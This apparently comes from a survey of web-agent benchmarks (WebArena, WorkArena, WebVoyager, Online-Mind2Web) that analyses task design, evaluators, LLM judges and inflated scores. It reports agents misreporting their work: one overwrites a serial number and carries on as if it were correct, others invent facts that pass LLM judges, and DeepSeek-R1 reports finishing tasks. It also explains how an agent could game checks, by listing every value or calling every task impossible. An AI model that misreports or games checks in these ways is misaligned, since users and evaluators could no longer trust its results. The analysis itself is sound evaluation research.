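A trace contains the expected request only if the agent works through the recorded browser. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Baya, an agent that works differently. Before it interacts with the site, Baya writes a Python program based on the task and a description of the site's API, the set of commands a site accepts directly from other software. A separate process then runs the program. This design prevents the agent from taking new instructions from malicious text on a page.

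A browser agent posts to the forum by submitting a form, and the evaluator checks for that submission and the redirect that follows. Baya can create the same post with a different request, or through a browser that the benchmark isn't recording. In either case, WebArena Verified would mark a correct run as failed.

Chow and colleagues therefore built their own evaluation. They kept the revised instructions but returned to WebArena's checks of the answer and the resulting page. For tasks that involve opening a page, they required the agent to report something found only on that page. They excluded multi-site tasks and did not use the map. Of the 623 single-site tasks they considered, they rejected 42 as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, which left 581. ServiceNow had already audited the rejected tasks, so its audit seems to have missed some problems, at least by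 the second team's standards.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 476 of the 581 tasks (81.9%), while an agent that used only the browser completed 52.3%. Neither figure is comparable with a score on the full benchmark, because the tasks and checks are different. The gap between the two agents is more informative. The browser agent finished far behind even though it had an extra way to pass, through WebArena Verified's own evaluator. However, Baya had API descriptions and guidance that Chow and colleagues had prepared for each site.

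Their objection is sound, but it only limits what the trace check can be used for. The expected request is good evidence when an agent does everything in the browser, but the check can produce false negatives when the agent also uses an API. Some testers already apply it to such agents. Feng and colleagues gave theirs command-line tools after finding that performance dropped when the agents could no longer query web APIs from scripts. If an agent changed something through one of these scripts, the browser's trace would not show it.

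Their baseline agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 14.2%, about the same as GPT-4 on the original WebArena in 2023. Missing requests could explain part of this low score, although the 180-second timeout may have mattered more. Checking the site's database would treat browser and API agents alike, but the tester would have to query or copy it before resetting the site.

### What the JSON reply tests

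Because every task requires a JSON reply, a score partly measures whether the agent can follow a format. ServiceNow responds that current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. Testers can check this for their own agent, because the evaluator labels an unreadable reply an "error" and a wrong one a "failure". Both score 0, but the summary file counts them separately.

A valid reply with the wrong label is harder to judge. An agent may open the right page but report NAVIGATE when the expected label is RETRIEVE. If the user wanted a number and got only a page, the agent should fail. But if the instruction was to "show" the user something, either label could be reasonable, and the score then depends on whether the agent interpreted the verb as ServiceNow did. The result file lists the agent's label next to the expected one, so a tester can count how many failures result from mismatched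 labels.

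## WorkArena: tasks in the ServiceNow enterprise platform

ServiceNow's researchers built WorkArena on their own company's product before they repaired WebArena. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support, equipment orders, expenses and staff records. WorkArena has 33 tasks on this platform, each with many variants. In *WorkArena++* (2024), Boisvert, Drouin and colleagues added 682 longer tasks built largely from the same parts.

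### Large pages and awkward controls

To filter a list of incidents in ServiceNow, an agent has to open a hidden menu, add as many as five conditions one at a time, fill in each one and press "Run". Setting an incident to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field on its form compulsory. Some form fields are on tabs that the agent has to open first. Drouin and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't find the "Cost center" field because it was on another tab. The agent typed the cost centre into "Serial number", overwriting the number it had just entered, and continued as though the serial number were correct.

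The pages' underlying code is also unusual, with nested iframes (pages embedded in other pages) and shadow DOMs (sections with their own separate element trees), and some HTML tags specific to ServiceNow. Software that reads only the outer page could miss much of the content.

The pages are also very long. Drouin and colleagues compared page sizes on WorkArena, WebArena and MiniWoB, an older set of 125 toy tasks such as clicking a particular button. Their agents could receive both the HTML and the accessibility tree on MiniWoB, but only the tree on the other two benchmarks, because the HTML there was too long. Even the shortest ServiceNow pages had enough HTML to fill the whole 40,000-token prompt the researchers allowed GPT-4o, and Llama 3's limit was a fifth of that. Trees can also be long, and *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues,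 2024) puts the largest at more than 100,000 tokens and the largest raw HTML at more than a million.

In the only test of a larger context limit, raising the limit did not improve Llama 3's success rate. The model completed 18.2% of the original WorkArena tasks with 13,000 tokens of context, 17.6% with 32,000, 14.8% with 64,000 and 17.9% with 130,000, with standard errors of about two points. Perhaps the tasks Llama 3 could do needed only the top of the page, in which case truncation would hurt a stronger agent more. Drouin and colleagues do not expect the result to hold for more complex tasks.

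### An order for six laptops

One WorkArena instruction begins "Go to the hardware store and order 6 'Sales Laptop'". It then lists five programs to enter as additional software and four checkboxes, of which only Adobe Acrobat should be ticked. Code generated this instruction by filling in a template that has 1,000 variants. A seed, a number that fixes the random choices, determines the values.

The setup code logs the agent in and opens the starting page. In the catalogue, the accessibility tree includes a link labelled "Hardware" with the identifier `a252`, so the agent can reply `click('a252')`. It then has to find the laptop, enter the software, tick the right box, change the quantity to six and press "Order Now". The benchmark's scripted solution takes about nine browser actions.

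The validator, WorkArena's name for its evaluator, then queries ServiceNow's database for the agent's order. It compares the item, quantity and specifications with the values in the instruction and returns 1 or 0. Placing an order ends the run, so one agent that ordered an iPad mini case instead of an iPad mini failed at once, with no chance to correct the mistake.

Other tasks need other checks:

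| Type | Tasks | Variants | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 12 | 6,900 | The list on the page has the requested filter or order |
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | The new database entry has the requested values |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | The answer matches one of a set of accepted answers |
| Service catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | The order in the database has the right items and options |
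| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | The answer contains the key numbers and labels |
| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | The right page is open, or the right user is logged in |

Only the form and catalogue tasks, 14 of the 33, are checked against stored records. This check would catch the overwritten serial number described above, because it compares the values in the database regardless of what the agent reported. Filtering a list changes only the view, so for those tasks the validator inspects the page. The dashboard check has the same weakness as WebArena's `must_include`, because an agent could pass by listing every value in a chart.

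For the knowledge-base task, Drouin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 articles, each containing one fact, such as the address of an office. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and ten alternative forms of each answer, but an agent can still fail by giving a correct answer in a form that isn't listed. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 to test whether the questions were answerable, because GPT-4 might have understood its own ambiguous wording.

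AgentRewardBench, a later audit of evaluators, found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs that WorkArena had marked as failures. If 5% of such verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about three times in ten.

### Setting up, cleaning up and upgrading

Each WorkArena task has code that creates what the task needs beforehand and removes it afterwards. This code is necessary because WorkArena runs on cloud instances of a commercial product, and testers cannot copy the software behind them. With WebArena, testers can delete a damaged shop and start another from its image.

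WorkArena++ also creates a new user account for every task and deletes it at the end. If an agent hides a column in a list, the next agent still sees it because it logs in as a different user. An installer gives all instances the same system settings, layouts and knowledge bases. Records for some tasks carry a tag such as "#SERIES-0cbf9a92-4", which presumably also helps to keep simultaneous runs separate. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues consider WorkArena safe for large-scale parallel testing, whereas they could run only two to four WebArena tasks at a time. However, a separate account gives weaker protection than a full reset, because deleting the account would not by itself restore a shared record that the agent had changed by mistake.

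Upgrades are a harder problem because a new version of the platform can move a field or rename a menu entry, and then a task or its validator may stop working. Testers can find such failures with the scripted solutions, which WorkArena calls oracles. The demonstration code in ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym* runs each oracle and then the validator. If a solution that used to pass now scores 0, the task needs repair. But each oracle follows only one route, so this test would miss an upgrade that made a task harder for agents or broke the check for a different correct route.

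ServiceNow has handled upgrades mainly by asking testers to use a particular release. An early version of its guide specified the Vancouver release. A later version, copied by Ecosyste.ms, specified Washington, with a warning that Washington instances would become scarcer after the Zurich release. Washington came out in February 2024, according to ServiceNow's *Washington DC security and notable fixes* (2024), and Zurich had received its first patch by September 2025, according to ServiceNow's *Zurich Patch 1* (2025).

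Testers now apply for access to instances that ServiceNow hosts for the benchmark. The terms allow ServiceNow to reset, wipe or decommission these instances at any time without notice. Repeating a WorkArena experiment therefore depends on the company's cooperation, whereas anyone who has kept a WebArena image can start the same shop in ten years. The terms also prohibit using the instances for training, although one advertised use of WorkArena++ was recording oracle runs as training data.

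### Three levels of instruction

WorkArena++ calls the original 33 tasks level 1, or L1. Its 682 new tasks are 341 workflows, each presented in two ways. In one of these, L2, the agent receives the steps in the chat. For one expense task, the steps are to open the "Expense Lines" module of the "Cost" application, filter the list by a tag, and delete expenses with duplicate descriptions, keeping only one. The agent does not have to discover which module holds expenses, but it still has to work out how to use the menu and build the filter.

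At L3 the chat message for the same workflow is only "Please complete the following task." The details are in a ticket on the starting page, which refers to an article in the company's knowledge base. The article's rules are to keep duplicates linked to other work first, then the oldest, then the most expensive. The agent must find and apply these rules, then mark the ticket as complete and save it. A gap between an agent's L2 and L3 scores therefore combines the difficulties of recognising the ticket as an assignment, finding the article, planning the steps and closing the ticket.

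The workflows include balancing work between employees, choosing investments within a budget and setting up an account and laptop for a new employee. Another 52 are impossible, for example because a form lacks the field the agent is supposed to fill in. In some of these the agent only has to say that the task is impossible, while in others it must also name the problem. Requiring the agent to name the problem makes a better test, because otherwise it can pass by calling every task impossible without opening a page. About 16 of the 235 tasks in the standard L2 evaluation seem to require only the declaration, so an agent that did this would score almost 7%.

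Each task also appears with the colours and logo of one of ten fictitious companies. This adds variety for agents that use screenshots, but probably makes little difference to those that read the accessibility tree.

### Scores from 2024

In the original tests, GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the L1 tasks, Llama 3 17.9% and GPT-3.5 6.1%. None completed any filtering tasks. Drouin and colleagues attribute this to the non-standard filter menu, but the limit of 15 steps may have contributed. The oracles for five of the six filtering tasks average more than 16 actions, and the one for creating a hardware record averages 47. Oracles don't necessarily use the fewest actions possible, but an agent limited to one action per step had little room for error.

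On WorkArena++, with a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o scored 3.0% at L2, or 3.8% with screenshots, which is less than an agent would get by calling every task impossible. No model completed any L3 task. Fifteen volunteers scored 93.9% at each level on a sample of 98 tasks. Eleven of them had worked at ServiceNow, though almost half of the fifteen had never used the product. They also had advantages over the agents, including no step limit and a button for checking whether they had finished. During the session, the organisers had to announce that a ticket counted as complete only after the user pressed "Update", because several people had forgotten to press it. These advantages can hardly explain such a large gap between people and agents.

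By the end of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.4% at L1 and 39.1% at L2, where an updated GPT-4o scored 8.5%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that Claude's training in computer use could explain its lead. At L3, Claude completed one of 235 tasks. The same agent scored 36.2% on WebArena, where the best systems have since passed 70%, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents could do on WorkArena.

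### BrowserGym and AgentLab

Drouin and colleagues built BrowserGym to run WorkArena, and it now gives agents the same interface to several other benchmarks, including WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. Each observation includes the page in its three forms and, for each element, its position, the fraction that is visible, and an identifier called a `bid`. The positions match the screenshot's pixel coordinates, so someone reading a stored run can mark exactly what the agent clicked.

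Elements in an iframe have the frame's letter in front of their number. In `a252`, the "a" stands for the frame that contains the catalogue. Agents sometimes drop the letter and call `click('252')`, which clicks an unrelated element if the outer page has one numbered 252 and produces an error otherwise.

Actions are short function calls. `fill('237', 'example value')` types text into a field, `send_msg_to_user` gives an answer and `report_infeasible` declares a task impossible. BrowserGym converts each call into code for Playwright, a library that controls browsers. If an action fails, for example because a menu covers a button, the error message appears in the next observation so the agent can try something else.

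A common interface makes it easier to test one agent on many benchmarks, but the scores may not match those from the original software. For example, according to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, BrowserGym's version of WebArena uses GPT-3.5 to compare free-form answers, while the original used GPT-4.

AgentLab, a companion package, runs the experiments and saves them. Each saved study includes the benchmark and software versions, the operating system and the time. A viewer called AgentXRay displays the observation, action and prompt at each step. The prompt shows how much of the page the model received after truncation.

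Other researchers can reuse such recordings without running the sites, as Wu and colleagues did when they wrote questions about WorkArena runs for LongMemEval-V2. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues also converted WebLINX, a collection of human browsing sessions, into BrowserGym's common format of observations and actions. Each recorded step became a separate task in which the agent predicts what the person did next. However, a WorkArena recording does not let anyone repeat the database query for a laptop order, because the cleanup code has already removed the order.

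AgentLab can also repeat an old run's actions on the same task and show how the new prompts differ from the old ones. This is a direct way to detect site drift or the effects of a ServiceNow upgrade. The first few steps are the most informative because once the pages differ, the old clicks may land on the wrong elements.

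## WebVoyager: tasks on fifteen public websites

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live public websites, including Amazon, Apple, BBC News, Booking.com, Coursera, GitHub, Google Flights and Google Search. It became the most widely used live benchmark for web agents, and several companies have reported scores near or above 90% on it.

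### Tasks written with a model's help

Hongliang He and colleagues started by rewriting tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection of crowdsourced web tasks. They gave samples of these to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it for new ones, then checked the results by hand and used them as further examples. This produced at least 40 tasks per site. They left out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, so most tasks involve finding something, such as a green Xbox controller rated above four stars.

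Only 22.3% of the tasks, about 143, have what He and colleagues call a "golden" answer, a full list of acceptable answers that should stay correct for a while. The rest have "possible" answers, because the task is open-ended, has too many correct answers to list, or depends on live information such as a fare. Comparing text with a reference answer, as WebArena does, would therefore not work for most of the tasks.

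Some tasks are hard for anyone to judge. One asks for a flight from Dublin to Athens and an analysis of the price graph for the next two months. The agent replied that it had analysed the graph and that the graph showed the trends. The WebVoyager paper presents this run as a success.

### A judge that reads the answer and the screenshots

For the main results, people judged each run from its full record of actions and screenshots. They passed 59.1% of the agent's runs and 40.1% of runs by a version that used the accessibility tree instead of screenshots.

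He and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, in which GPT-4V receives the task, the agent's answer and some screenshots, and decides whether the run succeeded. It doesn't receive the reference answer or the list of actions. On 300 runs, it agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it had only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it had all of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The extra screenshots also raised the success rate GPT-4V reported from 47.7% to 58.3%, so teams that give it different numbers of screenshots can get different scores for the same runs.

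The choice of judge also affects the scores. When He and colleagues used three models as both agents and judges, each judge ranked its own model's agent first. Claude 3 Opus passed 61.6% of its own runs, while GPT-4V passed 52.8% of those runs and GPT-4o passed 55.4%, and both ranked the Claude agent last. The other two judges favored their own agents by less than two points, which could be chance.

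A more serious weakness is that the judge's instructions tell it to accept anything in the answer that no screenshot shows, and to follow the screenshot only when the two conflict. An agent can therefore get credit for a fact it made up as well as for one it read outside the captured part of the page. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried the same method on newer agents and different tasks. It agreed with people only 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with o4-mini, and they name invented answers as a main cause. In one example, an agent had to find cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and listed cars in Wisconsin and California. Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the agent's final answer.

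### Expired dates and missing tasks

A task can still work after a price changes on Amazon, because the judge compares the answer with that day's screenshots, but it usually breaks once its dates have passed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit and revision of the benchmark, reports that more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. The team behind the agent Agent-E added eight months to the dates, while the team behind Browser Use, an open-source agent, changed only the year. A later date can make a task longer, because the agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

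Other tasks become outdated. Skyvern, which makes a browser agent, dropped a question about when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released because the headset was already on sale.

Teams disagree about which tasks have become impossible. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reports removing 55 tasks and mentions chocolate chip cookie recipes among the things the agent could not find. Akkil and colleagues object that many of the 55 were difficult rather than impossible. They also found that Skyvern had kept a cookie task but lowered the required rating from five stars to 4.5, which makes a suitable recipe much easier to find.

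The table below combines figures from the teams, Akkil and colleagues, and Steel.dev to show how much these omissions could matter. The last column counts every omitted task as a failure, which is too harsh for tasks that really were impossible.

| Agent | Tasks scored | Reported score | Score out of 643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.85% | 84.8% |
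| Browser Use | 586 | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| browser-control with Claude Fable 5 | 615 | 99.2% | 94.9% |

Browser Use leads Skyvern by three points in the reported scores but trails it by almost four in the last column. Browser Use's grading also favoured a high score, because its staff rechecked runs that the judge had marked "failed" or "unknown" but not those it had marked as successes. The rechecks could therefore only raise the score, since any false positives went uncorrected.

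Other scores on Steel.dev's list differ even more in method. The agent Notte is listed at 86.2%, based on its own reports of whether it had finished 30 tasks, each run eight times. When a language model graded its runs, the score was 79.0%.

Testing several agents under the same conditions removes many of these differences. In one such test of 641 tasks, reported by Le in *#1 on WebVoyager*, TinyFish scored 91.1%, Browser Use 88.3%, Smooth 86.6% and Notte 84.2%. TinyFish paid an outside laboratory to run the test, but the small gaps between agents suggest that much of the spread in published scores comes from how the agents were tested.

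### An agent that only searches Google

Xue and colleagues suspected that many WebVoyager tasks hardly required using the website. They built an agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the page has the answer. It cannot filter a list, fill in a form or do anything else on the site. They ran it on 100 WebVoyager tasks, sampled evenly across the sites, and judged by hand that it solved 51% of them.

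On 100 tasks from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the same agent solved 22%. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. The difference between its scores on the two benchmarks is far too large to be chance. Some of the 51% on WebVoyager was legitimate, since Google Search is one of that benchmark's 15 sites and should account for about seven of the sampled tasks. WebVoyager's original agent also had a dedicated action for going to Google, so searching didn't break the rules.

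An agent that scores near 90% can still operate websites, although less reliably than its score suggests. Suppose that 51% of tasks need only a search and that an agent scoring 89% completes all of them. It then completes 38 of every 49 remaining tasks, or 78%. Because the sample had only 100 tasks, the share that needs only a search could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%, which would put the agent's success on the rest between about 81% and 72%.

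Search shortcuts therefore cannot explain why Browser Use scored 89.1% on WebVoyager but only 30.0% when Xue and colleagues tested it on Online-Mind2Web. Harder tasks and stricter grading probably explain much of the drop. The step limit may also have contributed, because Xue and colleagues stopped Browser Use after 25 steps, while in its own WebVoyager test it had averaged 36 steps on Google Flights and 33 on Booking.com.

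Agents have also improved since then. The browser-control agent in the table passed 610 of 615 tasks in June 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Search alone could not produce that result, even if all 28 omitted tasks were counted as failures. But WebVoyager can no longer rank the best agents, because with only five failures left, a few mistakes by the judge could reverse their order.

### The 2026 audit and its rules

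For Emergence WebVoyager, two annotators reviewed all 643 tasks, and Akkil and colleagues compared how earlier teams had run them. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how teams ran and reported them.

| Shortcoming | Remedy in Emergence WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| Agents may finish a task on any website | The task names the site, and finishing elsewhere is a failure |
| Ambiguous wording, such as "book" for finding a hotel | The task says "find" |
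| Fixed dates | A script inserts dates relative to the day of the test |
| Dependence on the time of day, such as shops "open now" | The task gives a time, such as 10 a.m. |
| About 15% of tasks are too easy | Harder tasks replace them |
| Sites differ by country | Testers should use a US internet address |
| Teams treat CAPTCHAs and outages differently | Shared rules cover human help and retries |
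| Teams use different judging methods | People judge the runs |
| Annotators interpret success differently | Each task has written criteria |
| Teams edit and drop tasks as they choose | All teams use one revised set of 535 tasks |
| Most teams report only a success rate | Testers also record completion times and videos |

For the Bali hotel task, the script sets the arrival date 20 days after the test and the departure date 24 days after it. Every team therefore searches about equally far ahead, though the stay is now four nights instead of three. The task's difficulty can still vary because hotels may be fuller in some months than in others.

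The rule about websites only partly prevents agents from using a search engine as a shortcut. An agent asked for a zucchini lasagna recipe from Allrecipes now fails if it finds one elsewhere, but the task's wording doesn't forbid using Google to find the right Allrecipes page.

A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site that the task needs. Testers may repeat a run after a CAPTCHA, rate limit or outage, but not after a reasoning error or a crash in the agent's own software. These rules make it easier to compare the agents' abilities, but a browser that triggers more CAPTCHAs may not score lower, even though that difference matters to customers. By contrast, Skyvern ran its test on its own cloud browsers, arguing that websites trust an ordinary local computer more.

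Two researchers judge each run independently using the task's written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. If this figure comes from the Operator test below, where 68.6% of runs passed, they would agree about 57% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.9. The original study's annotators had a kappa of 0.7 before discussing their verdicts. The written criteria therefore seem to have helped considerably, although clearer tasks could explain some of the improvement.

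### Operator at 68.6% and 87%

Akkil and colleagues used the new version to test Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Its runs took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

The 18-point gap has several possible causes, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI overstated its result. Akkil and colleagues had removed easy tasks, added harder ones and counted a run as failed if it finished on the wrong site, all of which should lower a score. OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks and did not explain how it judged the runs. To separate these causes, someone would have to judge the same Operator runs under both sets of rules, on tasks that appear in both versions. Most of Akkil's team work for Emergence AI,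 which makes the competing Agent-E, though they have published the tasks and the annotation tool for others to check.

They somewhat overstate the case against automatic judges. They write that the best ones for WebVoyager disagree with people 20–40% of the time, citing Xue and colleagues. In that study, which used tasks from Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager's own judge disagreed with people in 18–29% of cases, depending on the agent and the judging model. Even an 18% error rate is much larger than the gaps between leading agents.

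### CAPTCHAs, banners and direct jumps

Two runs of the same task on a live site can encounter different obstacles. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied this on a platform where users submit tasks, two randomly chosen models attempt each one, and the user picks the better run. They identified three recurring problems from users' comments on individual steps in 109 comparisons, then tested five models on each problem.

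To study CAPTCHAs, they wrote 220 tasks on Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to another travel site in 60% of the tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in only 5% and usually kept trying to reach Expedia by other routes. An agent that found the right hotel on another site could pass under WebVoyager's original rules but would fail under Emergence WebVoyager's. The ranking of two agents could depend on this rule as much as on their skill. It could also depend on the tester's connection, because Expedia might not block the same agent on a different connection. Test sites that simulate network faults avoid this problem by giving every agent the same fault.

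Pop-up banners caused trouble even when agents detected them. In 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which showed a privacy banner, Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the banner every time but closed it in only six runs. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, never mentioned a banner, yet it reported finishing 43 of the tasks, more than any other model. It also ranked first in the users' votes. Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 misled users, but their data don't establish this. The list of page elements that R1 received may have included an article's text even when the banner covered the article in a screenshot. They also recorded only whether R1 reported finishing, not whether its answers were right.

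Banners also vary by location. Akkil and colleagues note that EU rules require cookie banners that a tester in the United States may never see. Agent-E's developers ran their WebVoyager test from India.

The third problem was that agents went straight to an address they expected to be useful instead of searching first. This saves steps if the page is there, but the site may be harder to use than one a search would have found. Anupam and colleagues tested for this with 100 trivia questions, and the behaviour almost vanished. In 500 attempts, one agent opened Wikipedia directly and nine answers came from memory, all from o4-mini. Trivia questions name no website, so they give an agent little reason to jump to one. In the Expedia tasks, which did name a site, agents jumped directly to an address in between 25% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 98% (o4-mini) of runs. WebVoyager's tasks are closer to the Expedia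 ones, and He and colleagues limited each run to 15 steps, so losing a few steps to a wrong address could make a run fail.

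## Online-Mind2Web: judging runs on live sites from screenshots

Xue and colleagues found that an agent limited to Google searches could solve about half of WebVoyager, then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. When they published it in April 2025, the best agent completed 61% of the tasks. By August 2026, human reviewers were passing almost 98% of the best agents' runs.

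### From stored pages to live sites

The original Mind2Web came out in 2023 with more than 2,000 crowdsourced tasks from 137 websites. For each task it stores the pages that one person visited and the actions they took. An agent tested on this data receives a stored page instead of a live site and predicts the person's next action. An agent that would have reached the same result through another menu gets no credit, because the stored copy lacks the pages on that route.

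Mind2Web-Live put 542 of these tasks, some of them revised, back on real websites. It replaces the full path with 2,439 checkpoints called key nodes, an average of 4.5 per task. A key node can be an address the agent must reach or an element it must use, and the agent may take any route between key nodes. But like WebArena's page checks, key nodes can fail correct runs after a site changes.

Each Online-Mind2Web task consists of an instruction, a starting website and the number of steps a human annotator needed. There is no reference path, checkpoint or reference answer. Before building the benchmark, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference path. The share that had become impossible is smaller, because a site redesign can make the reference path outdated while the task remains possible.

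Online-Mind2Web contains 167 unchanged tasks from Mind2Web, 24 rewritten ones, 34 tasks from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new tasks. It excludes ambiguous tasks and sites whose CAPTCHAs block agents. Tasks are classed as easy if the annotator needed up to five steps (83 tasks), medium if they took six to ten (143), and hard if they took more (74).

The sites kept changing. According to the update log on the benchmark's data page, *Online-Mind2Web*, the maintainers changed 36 tasks on November 3, 2025, because the tasks involved CAPTCHAs or no longer worked. By January 2, 2026, they had changed 49 of the 300 tasks at least once. Three of the six tasks they changed in April 2025 needed changing again in November. The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, but scores from early 2025 and 2026 still come from slightly different tests.

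### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

One task on the car-price site KBB is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price. WebJudge, the benchmark's LLM judge, assesses a run of this task in three steps.

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its explicit requirements. Here these would be used cars, the make, the model years and the sort order. Words such as "cheapest" or "highest" become a requirement to use the site's sort function.
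2. The model describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much evidence it gives about the requirements. Screenshots that score 3 or more go on to the next step, up to a limit of fifty according to *FocusMem* (2026), a study of agent memory that uses this judge.
3. The model receives the instruction, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and replies "success" or "failure".

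On the KBB task, OpenAI's Operator set the years to 2001–2012. This run fails because the judge's instructions require a filter to match the requested range exactly. The instructions include this mistake, with the same years, as an example of failure. Xue and colleagues may therefore have refined the instructions using some of the runs on which they then measured the judge's accuracy, which would make the measured accuracy slightly too high.

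A run also fails if the agent's filter is too narrow. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, every item shown qualifies, but the filter hides others that do too. Typing all the requirements into the search box also fails, because the results may not all meet them. These rules make sense for a user who wants a complete list, but they are harsh when the task asks for one suitable item and the agent finds it by reading the page.

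### Leaving out the agent's answer

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer partly because some agents, including SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, don't return one. Ignoring the answer also avoids the invented claims that misled WebVoyager's judge. For example, one Browser Use agent presented a job listing as the most recent without sorting the listings by date. The rules in OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* also require testers to remove all the agent's own statements from the action list.

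The omission creates a different kind of false positive. One task is to find the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways, and an agent that opened the right page but reported the wrong weight could pass. The published accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because Xue and colleagues' human annotators also worked from the instruction, actions and screenshots.

### Agreement with people, and long runs

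For six agents, at least two people labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge agreed with the human labels more often than the earlier judges did.

| Judge | Screenshots it uses | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | The last one | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | The relevant ones | 83.6% | 85.7% |

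Four of the six agents failed about 70% of the tasks, so a judge that labeled every run a failure would agree with people 61% of the time across all six. AgentTrek, another earlier judge, agreed with people 66.9% of the time on three of the weaker agents, below the 70% that labeling every run a failure would have scored.

The earlier judges did worst on long runs such as Operator's, which often exceed 100 screenshots. With GPT-4o, Autonomous Evaluation agreed with people on 84.7% of SeeAct's runs but only 71.7% of Operator's. Within Operator's runs, agreement fell for both Autonomous Evaluation and WebVoyager's judge as the number of steps rose, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. The last screenshot may not show a filter that the agent set much earlier, and a hundred screenshots at once can overload the model.

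WebJudge makes one model call per screenshot. Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots instead, which leaves two calls to a larger model per run. Agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%. WebJudge-7B was trained on runs from three of the six agents, but agreement also averaged 86.0% on the other three, compared with 84.1% for the version that uses o4-mini throughout.

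### The errors behind Operator's 58.3%

Human reviewers passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs (61.3%). WebJudge with o4-mini passed 175 (58.3%) and agreed with the reviewers on 251 (83.7%), so it got 49 wrong. Because it passed nine fewer runs than the reviewers did, those 49 must be 29 false negatives, where it failed a run the reviewers passed, and 20 false positives.

| | WebJudge: success | WebJudge: failure | Total |
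|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 155 | 29 | 184 |
| People: failure | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| Total | 175 | 125 | 300 |

The judged success rate is only three points too low because 20 failures judged as successes cancel out 20 of the successes judged as failures. Someone using these verdicts to study why Operator fails would read 125 runs, 29 of which were actually successes.

False positives and false negatives offset each other more for some agents than for others. The same calculation for Claude Computer Use 3.7 gives 40 false negatives and 13 false positives. Operator led Claude by five points in human judgments and by 11 points in WebJudge's.

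Across the six agents, WebJudge rejected between 16% and 31% of the successful runs. At those rates, a flawless agent would score between 69% and 84%. Scores above 90% therefore require human graders, a different judge, or successful runs that WebJudge rejects much less often.

A later test found a worse problem with false positives. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people label 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. WebJudge with o4-mini passed 40% of the runs that people had labelled as failures, and its accuracy was 64%. These rates imply that about 17 runs had succeeded and that WebJudge passed about 51 of the 106. The labelling guidelines treat invented claims as failures, and a judge that never reads the answer can easily miss such claims. The sample may also contain unusually many disputed runs,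 because WebJudge passed only 32% of Fara-7B's runs on the full benchmark.

The human verdicts were not very stable either. Cohen's kappa between annotators was only 0.53 to 0.57. After reading the reasoning of the researchers' own judge, the Universal Verifier, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed mistakes they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation.

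### From 61% to 97%

In the original 2025 test, only Operator (61.3%) and Claude Computer Use 3.7 (56.3%) beat SeeAct (30.7%). More than half of Operator's failures involved filters or sorting. The top score on *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University that has paused updates, is 42.3%, for SeeAct with GPT-5.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% for an agent that used only screenshots, up from 70.9% for its Atlas browser's Agent Mode. That spring, Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* reported 97% for Browser Use's commercial agent. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists newer scores from the official leaderboard, which ranks agents by human review.

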